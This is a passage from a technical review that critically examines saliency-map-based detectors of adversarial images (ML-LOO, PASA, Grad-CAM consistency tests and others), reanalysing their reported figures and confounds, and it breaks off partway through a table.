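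*ARB4WM* (2026) measures displacement and spread separately, though for agents that control simulated robots from camera images, not for image classifiers. In one task, an arm has to reach a target. A location's saliency is how much the agent's chosen action changes when a small patch there is hidden. Under attack, the share of saliency on the target fell for all four agents tested, by 24% to 40% of its original value. Entropy rose for three agents and fell for one. Averaged by type of attack, it rose for three types and fell for two, and none of these changes exceeded 0.007, from a clean level of about 0.98. Saliency therefore consistently moved off the target but did not consistently spread out. However, these results come from one frame of one task, and only about 3% of the saliency was on the target to begin with. The distance from the centre of mass to the target grew for two agents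 and shrank for the other two, which is unsurprising because this measure is affected by both movement and spread.

### Maps before and after an attack

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022) measured displacement on a much larger scale in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, the later version of their 2018 paper. They used the 38,245 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly, and attacked each with a single FGSM-like step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This changed the predicted class for 74.1% of the photographs. Wu and colleagues made an 8 by 8 Grad-CAM map of each photograph before and after the attack, kept the same number of highest-valued cells from each map, and averaged the IoU separately for successful and failed attacks.

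| Cells kept, out of 64 | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

The last column, which is not from Wu and colleagues, gives the average IoU of two sets of cells drawn at random. Much of the rise down each column occurs because larger sets overlap more by chance, and two random sets of 30 cells out of 64 will almost always share some. The maps of two unrelated photographs would probably overlap even more than random cells do, because Grad-CAM maps tend to be smooth blobs and photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a realistic floor would be higher.

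Successful attacks clearly moved the map more than failed ones at every setting, but not very far. An IoU of 0.393 means that about 2.8 of the five strongest cells stayed in place after a typical successful attack, compared with 3.6 after a failed one. Failed attacks also moved the map noticeably, even though the network's answer stayed the same.

Part of the gap may come from comparing maps for different classes. If Wu and colleagues mapped the predicted class, as is usual, each failed attack gave them two maps for the same class, whereas each successful attack gave them maps for two different classes. The regions that support "banana" and "toaster" would differ even in the clean photograph. A useful control would compare the clean photograph's map for the correct class with its map for the class that the attack later produces. If that IoU were also about 0.4, the displacement would come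 mainly from mapping a different class, and the altered pixels would have little effect. Wu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Wu and colleagues' claim that successful attacks also scatter the saliency has much weaker support. They kept the five highest-ranked cells before the attack and the five highest-ranked after it, which fixed the size of the salient area, so the IoU cannot measure whether that area grew. Spreading might still lower the IoU indirectly, because the cells in a nearly flat map differ so little that a small disturbance can change which ones rank highest. But a compact blob that moves elsewhere also lowers the IoU, and the averages do not distinguish the two. Their evidence for the scatter itself is a set of example pictures, including a series that follows the map through five rounds of an iterated attack. They already had the maps for 38,245 photographs, so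 they could have computed the entropy of each with little extra work.

At least some of those pictures also appear to show a map that a detector could not use, because the text describes them as maps for the true label, which a defender does not know. A successful attack leaves the network with little support for the true class, so a ragged map for that class would not be surprising. In Kotyan and Vargas's PGD examples, the Grad-CAM map for the correct class was strongly distorted, but the map for the predicted (wrong) class stayed on the same region as in the clean image, so a defender who looked only at that map would have seen nothing unusual.

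More recent attack papers rely on the same sort of evidence. *XSPA* (2026), which attacks vision-language models with thin X-shaped patterns, describes the resulting Grad-CAM maps as "more diffuse or displaced" without separating the two. *STROKE* (2026), whose attack hides roughly 2% of the picture, reports that the maps of a ResNet50 classifier often shift towards different regions, but does not claim that they become more diffuse. Both papers show selected examples without measuring either effect.

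To check that their results did not depend on Grad-CAM, Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour around one image. They kept the eight most important features, which for images are usually patches of similar colour and texture. The average IoU between clean and attacked images was 0.138 for successful attacks and 0.212 for failed ones. With ten features, it was 0.159 and 0.241. As with Grad-CAM, the IoU was lower for successful attacks, but 0.212 is very low for images that the network still classified correctly. LIME uses random samples, so two runs on the same unaltered photograph may also disagree. Without a measure of that disagreement, it is hard to say how much of the movement the attack caused. Wu and colleagues also describe the salient area in the LIME examples as "shrinking and scattered" after a successful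 attack, which complicates the idea of a wider map because the area would be smaller and broken into pieces.

### Overlap with the object

IoU can also compare a saliency map with the object itself, using the rectangle that ImageNet supplies around the object in each photograph. For every clean photograph, Wu and colleagues selected a salient area the same size as the rectangle and computed the IoU of the two. The mean was 0.647 for photographs whose classification the attack later changed and 0.701 for those whose classification it failed to change. The difference is small, since these values mean that about 79% and 82% of the salient area, respectively, lay inside the rectangle.

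The pattern is clearer among the 5,857 photographs with an IoU below 0.5. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of these, compared with about 72.5% of the rest (calculated from their totals). Wu and colleagues conclude that a network is easier to fool when it relies on something other than the object. That may be right, but object size could produce the same pattern. If a rectangle fills 80% of the picture, an equally large salient area must overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.6, wherever it lies. If the rectangle fills 10% of the picture, a random area of that size would have an IoU of only about 0.05. Low overlap is therefore partly a sign of a small object, and photographs of small objects may be easier to attack for other reasons. Settling this would require comparing photographs with objects of similar size.

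Among the low-overlap photographs, the network's average confidence before the attack was higher for those on which the attack succeeded (0.894) than for those on which it failed (0.794). This is surprising, because one would expect confident answers to be harder to change. Wu and colleagues think the network based its confidence on features unrelated to the object, which an attack can easily disturb, but they did not test this explanation directly.

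Without a clean copy of the incoming image, a defender cannot compute how far the saliency map has moved. Checking whether the map lies on the object would require a person or a second program to find the object first, and an attacker could try to fool that program too. The check would also raise false alarms on clean images. The 5,857 low-overlap photographs are 15% of all those that Inception v3 classified correctly, and in each of them at least a third of the salient area lay outside the rectangle. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, also notes that networks do not necessarily use the salient object when they classify a clean image correctly.

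### Classifiers trained on the whole map

A second classifier can learn to recognise attacked images from the whole saliency map, without a clean copy for comparison. Zhang and colleagues computed saliency maps from input gradients, added each map to its image as extra colour channels, and trained a network to label the result clean or adversarial. On MNIST, this detector correctly labelled at least 99% of both clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the figure was between 91% and 98%, depending on the attack. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it detected 84% of Carlini-Wagner images and 90% to 94% of images from FGSM and its iterated versions, but wrongly flagged 7% to 11% of clean images.

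It isn't clear that the saliency map produced these good results. Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on the feature maps of the classifier's first layer, without saliency, and it caught about 99% of attacks. They added saliency mainly to make it harder to fool the classifier and the detector together. They do not report how the combined detector performs on its usual test images when it receives only the image or only the map.

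Two details suggest that the detector learned to recognise the added perturbation. The CIFAR-10 classifier was right on only 81% of clean test images. By Zhang and colleagues' premise, the 19% it misclassified should also have had wrong-looking maps, yet the detector trained on FGSM flagged just 2% of clean images, apparently over the same test set. A detector that responded to wrong maps in general would presumably have flagged many more. Zhang and colleagues also remark that the saliency map of an attacked MNIST image looks much like the perturbation. This makes sense for FGSM, which builds its perturbation from the signs of a gradient.

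The detector also transferred unevenly between attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, a detector trained on FGSM images of MNIST digits was 100% accurate on FGSM but only 75% to 78% accurate on the iterated attacks. Detectors trained on iterated attacks were 99% accurate on FGSM. If all of these attacks produced the same diffuse map and the detector relied on it, training on any one of them should have been enough to detect the others.

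In *Adversarial example detection based on saliency map features*, Wang and Gong (2021) computed saliency maps from several hidden layers. They found that the maps of clean and adversarial images differ more from layer to layer, and built a detector from features of all these maps. They report that it detects gradient-based, optimisation-based and black-box attacks about as well as the best methods of the time. Their maps are not normalised, so they retain the total amount of saliency, which entropy discards. An unusually large or small total could therefore distinguish adversarial images from clean ones even if their saliency covered the same cells in the same proportions.

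### Consistency tests

Another approach changes the incoming image slightly and checks whether the network's behaviour stays consistent, using the altered copy in place of the missing clean image. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, computed a Grad-CAM map, overlaid it on the image in a proportion $\theta$, and classified the result. They reasoned that the overlay should emphasise the object in a clean image and leave the predicted class unchanged, but would emphasise another region in an adversarial image and might change the class. They therefore flagged an image as adversarial if its class changed.

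To strengthen the test, Ye and colleagues added what they call noise. It isn't random noise: they either swapped the red and blue channels or subtracted the average colour of the training images. They expected a network to recognise a dog from its outline after such a change, while the finely tuned perturbation would lose some of its effect. Their figures for the VGG16 classifier on ImageNet make it possible to separate the contribution of the saliency map from that of the colour change:

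| Test | Clean images flagged (%) | FGSM caught (%) | Carlini-Wagner caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map overlay, $\theta = 0.1$ | 5.2 | 18.4 | 30.4 |
| Map overlay, $\theta = 0.5$ | 30.5 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Channel swap, no map | 5.2 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Channel swap and overlay, $\theta = 0.1$ | 5.7 | 69.5 | 47.8 |
| Mean subtraction, no map | 6.3 | 82.8 | 63.8 |
| Mean subtraction and overlay, $\theta = 0.1$ | 6.3 | 82.8 | 69.6 |

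Most of the detection comes from the colour change. With mean subtraction, adding the saliency map does not improve detection of FGSM and improves detection of Carlini-Wagner by about six percentage points. With the channel swap, it makes both results slightly worse. A stronger overlay catches more attacks but also flags many clean images. On ResNet50, the overlay alone at $\theta = 0.5$ flagged 76.3% of clean images and 77.2% of Carlini-Wagner images, so it hardly distinguished between them. No step measures how diffuse the saliency map is.

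The results also carry over poorly to CIFAR-10. Sim and Song (2025) retested both versions on that dataset in *A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention*. Both did relatively well against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner but poorly against FGSM, PGD and BIM, whereas Ye and colleagues had caught more FGSM than Carlini-Wagner images at these settings. Ye and colleagues had left CIFAR-10 out of their results, partly because its small images gave poor saliency maps.

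Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, used actual Gaussian noise. They were partly motivated by example pictures in which positive scores covered more pixels in adversarial images than in clean ones, which is a claim about spread. Their detector measures something else. It adds noise to the incoming image $x$ to obtain $\tilde x$, and computes two changes,

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(\tilde x) - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|M(\tilde x) - M(x)\|_1,$$

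where $Z$ contains the raw class scores, $M$ is the integrated-gradients map, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. It flags the image if either change falls on the wrong side of a threshold learned from clean images. A large $\delta_2$ can mean that the saliency moved or spread out, but also that every score doubled in place.

The map may not even add much to the class scores. For a network with a single layer and weights $w$, Bhusal and colleagues derive the approximation

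$$\delta_2 \approx |F(\tilde x) - F(x)| \cdot \frac{\|\Delta \odot w\|_1}{|\Delta \cdot w|}, \qquad \Delta = \tilde x - x,$$

in which $F$ is the network's output and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The map changes in proportion to the output. They take this as a reason to expect that the map's sensitivity will be informative, but it also implies that much of that information is already in the output. Real networks have many layers, so the relation is only a guide.

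In the experiments, both quantities separated clean from adversarial images, but the direction depended on the dataset. Noise changed the adversarial images more on MNIST, but the clean images more on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues explain the reversal by where attacked images lie, which is close to the training data for simple digits but well outside it for colour photographs. Another possible reason is that their noise setting was 30 times larger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. They chose each setting for the best detection, so the method depends partly on the attacks, even though its thresholds come from clean images alone.

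The detector's average AUC was 0.83 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.80 for a VGG classifier and 0.93 for a ResNet. The AUC varied widely between attacks. On MNIST, it was 0.98 to 0.99 against PGD but only 0.58 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.55 to 0.62 against BIM, although BIM and PGD differ mainly in their starting point and number of steps.

Sim and Song's own detector comes closest to measuring displacement without a clean copy. It first tries to restore the correct label. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, passes its reconstruction to a second classifier, and the two are trained together on clean and adversarial images. This gives a restored label to set beside the original classifier's label. The detector then makes a Grad-CAM map for each label and takes the ten strongest points of each. For each of the 20 points, it computes the silhouette coefficient

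$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other points from the same map and $b$ the average distance to the points from the other map. Two tight clusters far apart give an average near 1, and overlapping clusters give one near or below 0. The detector flags any image with a score above 0.

Sim and Song tested this on CIFAR-10 with three classifiers and five attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Average accuracy was between 91% and 93%. They also tried AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, on 2,500 clean and 2,500 adversarial images. The detector caught over 93% of the attacks, with an accuracy above 91%. If the true figures are close to these minimums, it also flagged about one in ten clean images.

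It is unclear how much of this success depends on the maps. When the restored label matches the original one, the detector compares two maps for the same class. If both maps come from the incoming image, they will be identical and score about −0.1, so the detector can raise an alarm only when the labels differ. Sim and Song's examples of failure fit this reading. The detector missed attacks when the autoencoder failed to restore the label, and it raised false alarms over similar classes such as cats and dogs. Simply comparing the two labels might work nearly as well, but they don't report this comparison.

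A diffuse map would also make an attack harder to detect, because scattering its ten points across the picture would increase $a$ and lower the silhouette coefficient towards zero. Most adversarial images in the tests scored close to 1, which requires compact clusters in different places. We can infer little about the rest of the map from these scores, though, because the ten strongest pixels will usually sit side by side around a single peak once software has enlarged the coarse Grad-CAM grid.

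## Differences among importance scores

Yang and colleagues reported that adversarial images have "a larger dispersion" in their importance scores, meaning that the scores differ more from one another, not that the saliency map covers more of the picture. A map can cover more of the picture while its scores become less dispersed.

Yang and colleagues tried three measures of score dispersion. For a map with scores $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and mean $\bar M$, they are:

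- the standard deviation, $\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}$;
- the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of $|M_i - m|$, where $m$ is the median score;
- the interquartile range (IQR), $Q(0.75) - Q(0.25)$, where a share $p$ of the scores lies below $Q(p)$.

The standard deviation gives most weight to extreme scores. The IQR is the width of the middle half of the scores, so it takes no account of how high the top quarter goes. Here are all three for some maps with 16 cells, next to the entropy from the earlier test of spread:

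| Map | Entropy (bits) | Standard deviation | MAD | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 in every cell | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 in eight cells, 0 in the others | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| The same map multiplied by ten | 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 1 in one cell, 0 in the others | 0 | 0.242 | 0 | 0 |
| +1/16 in eight cells, −1/16 in the others | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The first map is as diffuse as possible, and its scores have a standard deviation of zero. Concentrating the same total evenly in half the cells lowers the entropy by one bit and raises the standard deviation to 0.0625. If the $N$ scores $p_i$ are positive and add up to one, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i p_i^2 - \frac1{N^2}}$, which grows as the scores become more unequal. Among such maps, those with a larger standard deviation are usually more compact.

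Multiplying a map by ten multiplies all three dispersion measures by ten but doesn't change the entropy, because dividing by the total removes the scale. The fourth map has a large standard deviation but an IQR of zero, since 15 of its 16 scores are identical. The last map includes negative scores, which can occur with leave-one-out because masking a pixel sometimes makes the predicted class more likely. Entropy doesn't depend on the signs, so it is the same for this map as for a perfectly even one, although the scores are as dispersed as those of the second map. Neither entropy nor the dispersion measures depend on the positions of the cells.

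### Scores near the decision boundary

Leave-one-out scores can become larger for a reason that has little to do with where the network finds its evidence. As an illustration, suppose that a network has only two classes and computes a single number $z$, the logit, which it converts to a probability for the predicted class:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The decision boundary is at $z = 0$, where both classes have a probability of one half. Suppose masking a pixel lowers the logit by 0.2. If the logit starts at 6, the probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9970, and the pixel's leave-one-out score is about 0.0005. If the logit starts at 0.5, the probability falls from 0.622 to 0.574, and the score is 0.048. The pixel contributes the same evidence in both cases, but its score is almost 90 times larger near the boundary.

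The same thing happens to every pixel at once. If pixel $i$ contributes $w_i$ to the logit and $w_i$ is small, then

$$M_i \approx f(1-f)\,w_i.$$

The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.235 at a logit of 0.5 and 0.0025 at a logit of 6. It multiplies the standard deviation, the MAD and the IQR, but cancels out of the entropy. The dispersion of an image's scores could therefore grow nearly a hundredfold as the image moves towards the decision boundary, even if the relative importance of its pixels doesn't change.

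This is a toy model. Real networks have more classes, and an attack also changes the $w_i$. But it suggests that the statistic may detect nearness to a decision boundary rather than attacks as such. An attack that stops once the class changes leaves its image close to the boundary, but many clean images are close to it too. For example, a blurred photograph of what could be a cat or a dog would probably have large leave-one-out scores. Yang and colleagues' test set left out many such images because it contained only correctly classified ones.

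If nearness were the whole explanation, a test could also use the predicted probability, which gives $f(1-f)$ after a single run of the network and so takes much less computation. Yang and colleagues compared their method with three other detectors, but not with a threshold on the predicted probability, so it is hard to know how much the thousands of masked copies improve detection.

They offer a similar explanation, conjecturing that attacks push an image into an "unstable region" of the decision surface. An experiment in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) is consistent with this. Jha and colleagues ranked each image's features with integrated gradients and masked more and more of the highest-ranked ones. The networks' answers withstood this masking for clean images, but not for images from DeepFool, FGSM, Carlini-Wagner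 or PGD. Masking would easily change an answer that had only narrowly beaten the alternatives. Jha and colleagues also describe the features behind the wrong answer as concentrated, especially in attacks that work on physical objects. This is nearly the opposite of a diffuse map. Nearness to the decision boundary may also matter for the sliding-mask detector in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*.

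### How ML-LOO works

Yang and colleagues built their detector, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), in two stages. The first uses only the network's output. The program computes the interquartile range (IQR) of an image's leave-one-out scores and flags the image if the IQR is above a threshold.

Yang and colleagues compared the three dispersion measures on a ResNet, and all three separated clean images fairly well from Carlini-Wagner, JSMA and PGD images. They chose the IQR because it had the highest AUC for each attack. Most of the Carlini-Wagner images had more dispersed scores than both their own originals and an arbitrary clean image. The second comparison matters because a deployed detector would not have the originals.

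The single threshold failed when attacks varied in confidence. Yang and colleagues give no figures for this, but the toy model shows why to expect it. Suppose an attacker uses the Carlini-Wagner attack and requires the wrong class to lead by a margin $\kappa$. At a margin of 1, the factor $f(1-f)$ is about 0.2 and the scores are large. At a margin of 6, the factor is the same as for a clean image with a logit of 6. At a margin of 29, it is less than a trillionth, so the scores are close to zero. A rule that flags large dispersion would catch the first image and miss the other two.

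The second stage adds neurons from inside the network. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a high-confidence adversarial image still resembles its original in the first layers and drifts away from it gradually, so neurons in the middle should retain some uncertainty. If $f_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, the importance of feature $i$ to that neuron is

$$M_i^{(n)} = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)}),$$

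where $x_{(i)}$ is again the image with feature $i$ masked. This requires no extra runs, because the network computes these activations anyway on its way to an answer. There may also be a simpler reason why it helps. Activations in the middle of a network don't pass through the final conversion to probabilities, so a confident answer doesn't shrink these scores as it does at the output.

Each neuron now has its own array of scores and its own IQR. Neurons work on different scales, so Yang and colleagues combined the IQRs by logistic regression:

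$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_n v_n\,\mathrm{IQR}(M^{(n)})\big)}.$$

ML-LOO fits the coefficients $b$ and $v_n$ to a set of clean and adversarial images, so it needs examples of attacks in advance, unlike the entropy test of Yap and colleagues or the single threshold. It also differs from a test for scattered maps, because most of the arrays describe what mattered to an internal neuron, and the regression may treat either a large or a small IQR as suspicious, depending on the sign of $v_n$.

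### Results for known and unfamiliar attacks

Yang and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial images with each attack. They trained the detector on half of these and their clean originals, and tested it on the rest. In a second experiment, they trained the detector on Carlini-Wagner images only and tested it on the other attacks. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack in the test | AUC, trained on the same attack | Caught at 1% false positives | AUC, trained on Carlini-Wagner | Caught at 1% false positives |
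|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% | – | – |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 0.992 | 72% |
| Boundary | 0.997 | 92% | 0.994 | 82% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 0.984 | 45% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 0.796 | 4% |
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 0.879 | 21% |

For a detector trained on the same attack it was tested on, these were excellent results in 2020. Yang and colleagues compared ML-LOO with three leading detectors of the time, all of which look for unusual activations and do not use saliency. LID estimates how many dimensions the activations of nearby images fill, Mahalanobis measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class, and KD+BU combines a density estimate with a measure of the network's uncertainty. The best of the three caught 57% of the Carlini-Wagner images at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 86% for ML-LOO. The exception was JSMA, where LID had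 a marginally higher AUC and caught slightly more images at the same false positive rate.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues print the same 48 figures twice, apparently by a copying error, once for Carlini-Wagner, PGD and FGSM and once for JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary. The figures fit the second group better. The duplicated AUCs for LID are 0.73 to 0.75. On the other CIFAR-100 classifier, LID has a similar AUC for JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary (0.71 to 0.74) but a much higher one for PGD and FGSM (0.98). The DenseNet's Carlini-Wagner result, the earlier example of a high AUC with few attacks caught, may therefore be the result for JSMA.

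The second experiment shows more about what the detector responds to. DeepFool, Boundary and JSMA usually leave their images close to the decision boundary, as Carlini-Wagner does at $\kappa = 0$. A detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images recognised images from the other three attacks almost as well as a detector trained on them. FGSM images can lie at any distance from the boundary, and the same detector caught only 4% of them at a 1% false positive rate, down from 82%.

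The drop for PGD is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The transfer test seems to have used PGD images of mixed strength, because KD+BU's scores in it match those from a separate experiment on such images but differ from those in the main test. A detector trained on PGD images of mixed strength had an AUC of 0.953 on that set, which is the fairer figure to compare with 0.879. For FGSM, KD+BU's scores are the same in the transfer and main tests, so the drop from 0.997 to 0.796 appears to compare results on the same set of images.

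Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on one attack can recognise others, and that their detector, ML-LOO, catches significantly more at low false positive rates. This is fair for DeepFool and Boundary but not for FGSM, where LID caught 7% and Mahalanobis 6% at a 1% false positive rate, both slightly more than ML-LOO. LID, which does not use saliency, also did worse on FGSM, with an AUC of 0.610 compared with 0.990 on DeepFool. This suggests that the difference comes mainly from where the attacks leave their images.

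### Attacks of mixed confidence

Yang and colleagues then trained ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner images with a margin $\kappa$ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They did the same with PGD images whose budget $\varepsilon$ varied from 1/255 to 8/255. They tested each detector on new images from the same mixture, and on weaker and stronger versions of the attack. These are the results, again for the ResNet on CIFAR-10:

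| Test images | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | 0.711 | 12% | 34% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed $\kappa$ | 0.840 | 25% | 59% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 50$ | 0.988 | 87% | 97% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | 0.767 | 9% | 33% |
| PGD, mixed $\varepsilon$ | 0.953 | 60% | 84% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | 0.996 | 89% | 99% |

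The mixed Carlini-Wagner test is a good check on whether the detector only measures nearness to the boundary. Yang and colleagues chose the margins so that the network would be about as confident about the adversarial images as about the clean ones, which makes confidence much less useful for telling them apart. ML-LOO still reached an AUC of 0.840, while the other three detectors were between 0.62 and 0.65, so the internal neurons must provide some information that the network's confidence does not.

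But this is far from a practical detector. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial and it caught 25% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, it would raise about 40 false alarms for every attack caught.

The result for $\kappa = 0$ is stranger, because broader training made ML-LOO much worse at detecting this easiest kind of attack. These images are probably the same as the Carlini-Wagner images in the main test, since KD+BU's scores on the two sets match. ML-LOO's AUC was 0.995 after training on $\kappa = 0$ and 0.711 after training on the mixture, and the share it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 86% to 12%.

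A likely reason is that the regression gives each neuron's IQR a single coefficient. At the output, images near the boundary have unusually large dispersion and images with a very high margin have unusually small dispersion, so one coefficient cannot mark both as suspicious. The regression then has to rely on other neurons, and these seem to respond to the strength of the attack, since both detectors did best on the strongest version and worst on the weakest. A stronger attack usually alters the image more, which presumably moves internal activations further from their normal range. If so, ML-LOO can detect both nearness to the boundary and the size of the disturbance, and neither requires the saliency map to cover more of the picture.

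In all of these tests the attacker did not know about the detector, and ML-LOO did worse against one who did.

### The cost of masking every pixel

Yang and colleagues name the number of queries as a limitation of their method, which runs the network on each masked copy of an image. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 masked copies, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of runs and roughly quadruples the computation a convolutional network does in each, so the total computation grows about 16-fold.

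In *Segmentation Fault*, Al Bared and Nassar (2021) timed their own implementation. They masked whole pixels instead of single colour values, which reduces the number of runs for a CIFAR-10 image to 1,024. On a data-centre graphics processor, a batch of 128 images took about 80 seconds, or 0.6 seconds per image. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels, so it would take about 30 seconds at the same speed per run, or about 25 minutes if each run also took 49 times as long.

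Yang and colleagues suggest masking only a random sample of pixels. This should work fairly well for the IQR. With 500 sampled pixels, the estimated 25th percentile would typically fall between about the 23rd and 27th percentiles of the full set of scores, whatever the size of the image. The number of runs would no longer grow with resolution. However, a single pixel in a large photograph hardly affects the answer, so the scores could become too small to be useful.

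Al Bared and Nassar masked whole segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. When they set a common segmentation method to about 64 segments and used scores for the ten output classes, a batch took 3.3 seconds instead of 45. The AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.947 for Carlini-Wagner and from 0.829 to 0.809 for FGSM. Dispersion among a few dozen segments is therefore nearly as informative as dispersion among 1,024 pixels, at least for images this small.

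### Later comparisons

Al Bared and Nassar's pixel-by-pixel version is also an independent test of ML-LOO. Their classifier was a small convolutional network with 89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They computed the IQR for the predicted class alone, for all ten output classes, or for about 3,800 neurons in the last 20 layers, and replaced logistic regression with a method based on decision trees.

| Scores used | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
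|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.918 | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Ten output classes | 0.967 | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.829 |
| About 3,800 neurons | 0.984 | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.763 |
| Yang and colleagues, ResNet | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

All figures are AUCs. Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, because Al Bared and Nassar report a second set of results, apparently from the same experiment, that differs by about that much or more. The AUC is 0.836 instead of 0.763 for DeepFool, and 0.956 instead of 0.984 for Carlini-Wagner. The choice of classifier for the IQRs also matters a lot. A random forest had an AUC of 0.929 for Carlini-Wagner with ten output classes, but only 0.660 with the thousands of neurons.

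For every attack except Carlini-Wagner, the gap between the last two rows is much larger than that. Part of it may come from failed attacks. In a sample batch, FGSM left 41% of the images correctly classified at the smallest of three strengths, and about 22% on average across the three. Al Bared and Nassar seem to have counted every attacked image as adversarial, whether or not the attack worked. If the failures looked just like clean images, no detector could have an AUC above about 0.89 for FGSM, so 0.871 would be close to the best possible. For PGD, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.94, and the detector scored well below that.

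About 17% of the Carlini-Wagner images in the sample batch were still correctly classified. If the detector could not distinguish such images from clean ones, its AUC would be at most 0.91, but it was 0.984. If the batch was typical, the detector must have flagged many images that did not fool the network. The attack may have left these images just short of the decision boundary, where the scores are already large. But DeepFool should also leave its images near the boundary, and its results were no better than those for FGSM, so nearness to the boundary can't fully explain the high Carlini-Wagner AUC.

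Al Bared and Nassar are cautious about treating larger dispersion as an effect common to all attacks. Bhusal and colleagues' *PASA* experiments, which included a version of the method, gave more reason for doubt. They call this version U-LOO, but it doesn't use leave-one-out scores. It computes the IQR of an integrated-gradients map and flags the image if the IQR exceeds a threshold learned from clean images. This takes about 0.05 seconds per image and needs no training on attacks, but it also leaves out the internal neurons, so it tests the single threshold and not ML-LOO.

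U-LOO's AUC, averaged over the attacks, was 0.90 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.51 for a VGG classifier and 0.61 for a ResNet, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.65. On ImageNet it was 0.45 for a MobileNet and 0.47 for a ResNet, slightly worse than chance. Yang and colleagues had found integrated gradients weaker than leave-one-out on their CIFAR-10 ResNet but still "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with 0.61. However, the attacks differed. For example, Yang and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner attack minimised the $L_2$ size of the change, while Bhusal and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ version.

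The ImageNet averages combine attacks with opposite results. The AUC was between 0.57 and 0.75 against PGD, but between 0.15 and 0.19 against BIM. Against Carlini-Wagner, it was 0.11 for the MobileNet and 0.15 for the ResNet. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the adversarial images usually had less dispersed scores than the clean ones, so flagging images with a small IQR instead would have worked rather well.

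One cause may be the quantity that the map explains, which Bhusal and colleagues' analysis takes to be the raw class score, not the probability. On that scale, a pixel's contribution of 0.2 stays 0.2 and isn't magnified near the decision boundary. A class that only just wins may also have a lower raw score, which leaves less to distribute among the pixels and so tends to reduce the dispersion. This would fit the Carlini-Wagner attack, which they ran with $\kappa = 0$, but it doesn't explain why BIM at its largest budget had the same problem.

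The other possibility is a flaw in the test images. MagNet, a detector that compares an image with a reconstruction of it and doesn't use saliency, had AUCs between 0.02 and 0.04 on the same BIM and Carlini-Wagner images, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. This could happen if the experimenters scaled the pixel values of the clean and adversarial images differently. Integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, so such a difference would also affect its dispersion. The near-chance results on CIFAR-10 show no such anomaly and are probably better evidence against a fixed threshold. In an earlier re-test, Bhusal and colleagues also had to choose a different statistic and threshold for each dataset.

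Bhusal and colleagues also applied U-LOO to records of network traffic, which a classifier has to sort into attacks and normal use. The AUC was between 0.63 and 0.76, depending on the method used to disguise the attacks. The features of these records are not arranged in space, so their saliency cannot be spatially diffuse, but how much the importance scores differ can still vary from record to record.

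## Whether the signal survives a change of saliency method, dataset or model

In their *SoK* survey, Bhusal and colleagues had to reverse one of their rules when they tried it on another dataset. If attacks generally made saliency maps diffuse, a rule that works on one dataset should also work on another, perhaps with a different threshold.

### Opposite rules for two datasets

They used PGD to attack LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST digits, and ResNet-50, a much deeper one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They summarised each saliency map by its median absolute deviation (MAD) or its "coefficient of IQR", and chose a threshold for each dataset after looking at the distributions.

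| Dataset | Statistic | Flag the image if | Precision | Recall | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAD | above 0.011 | 82.9% | 82.4% | 17% |
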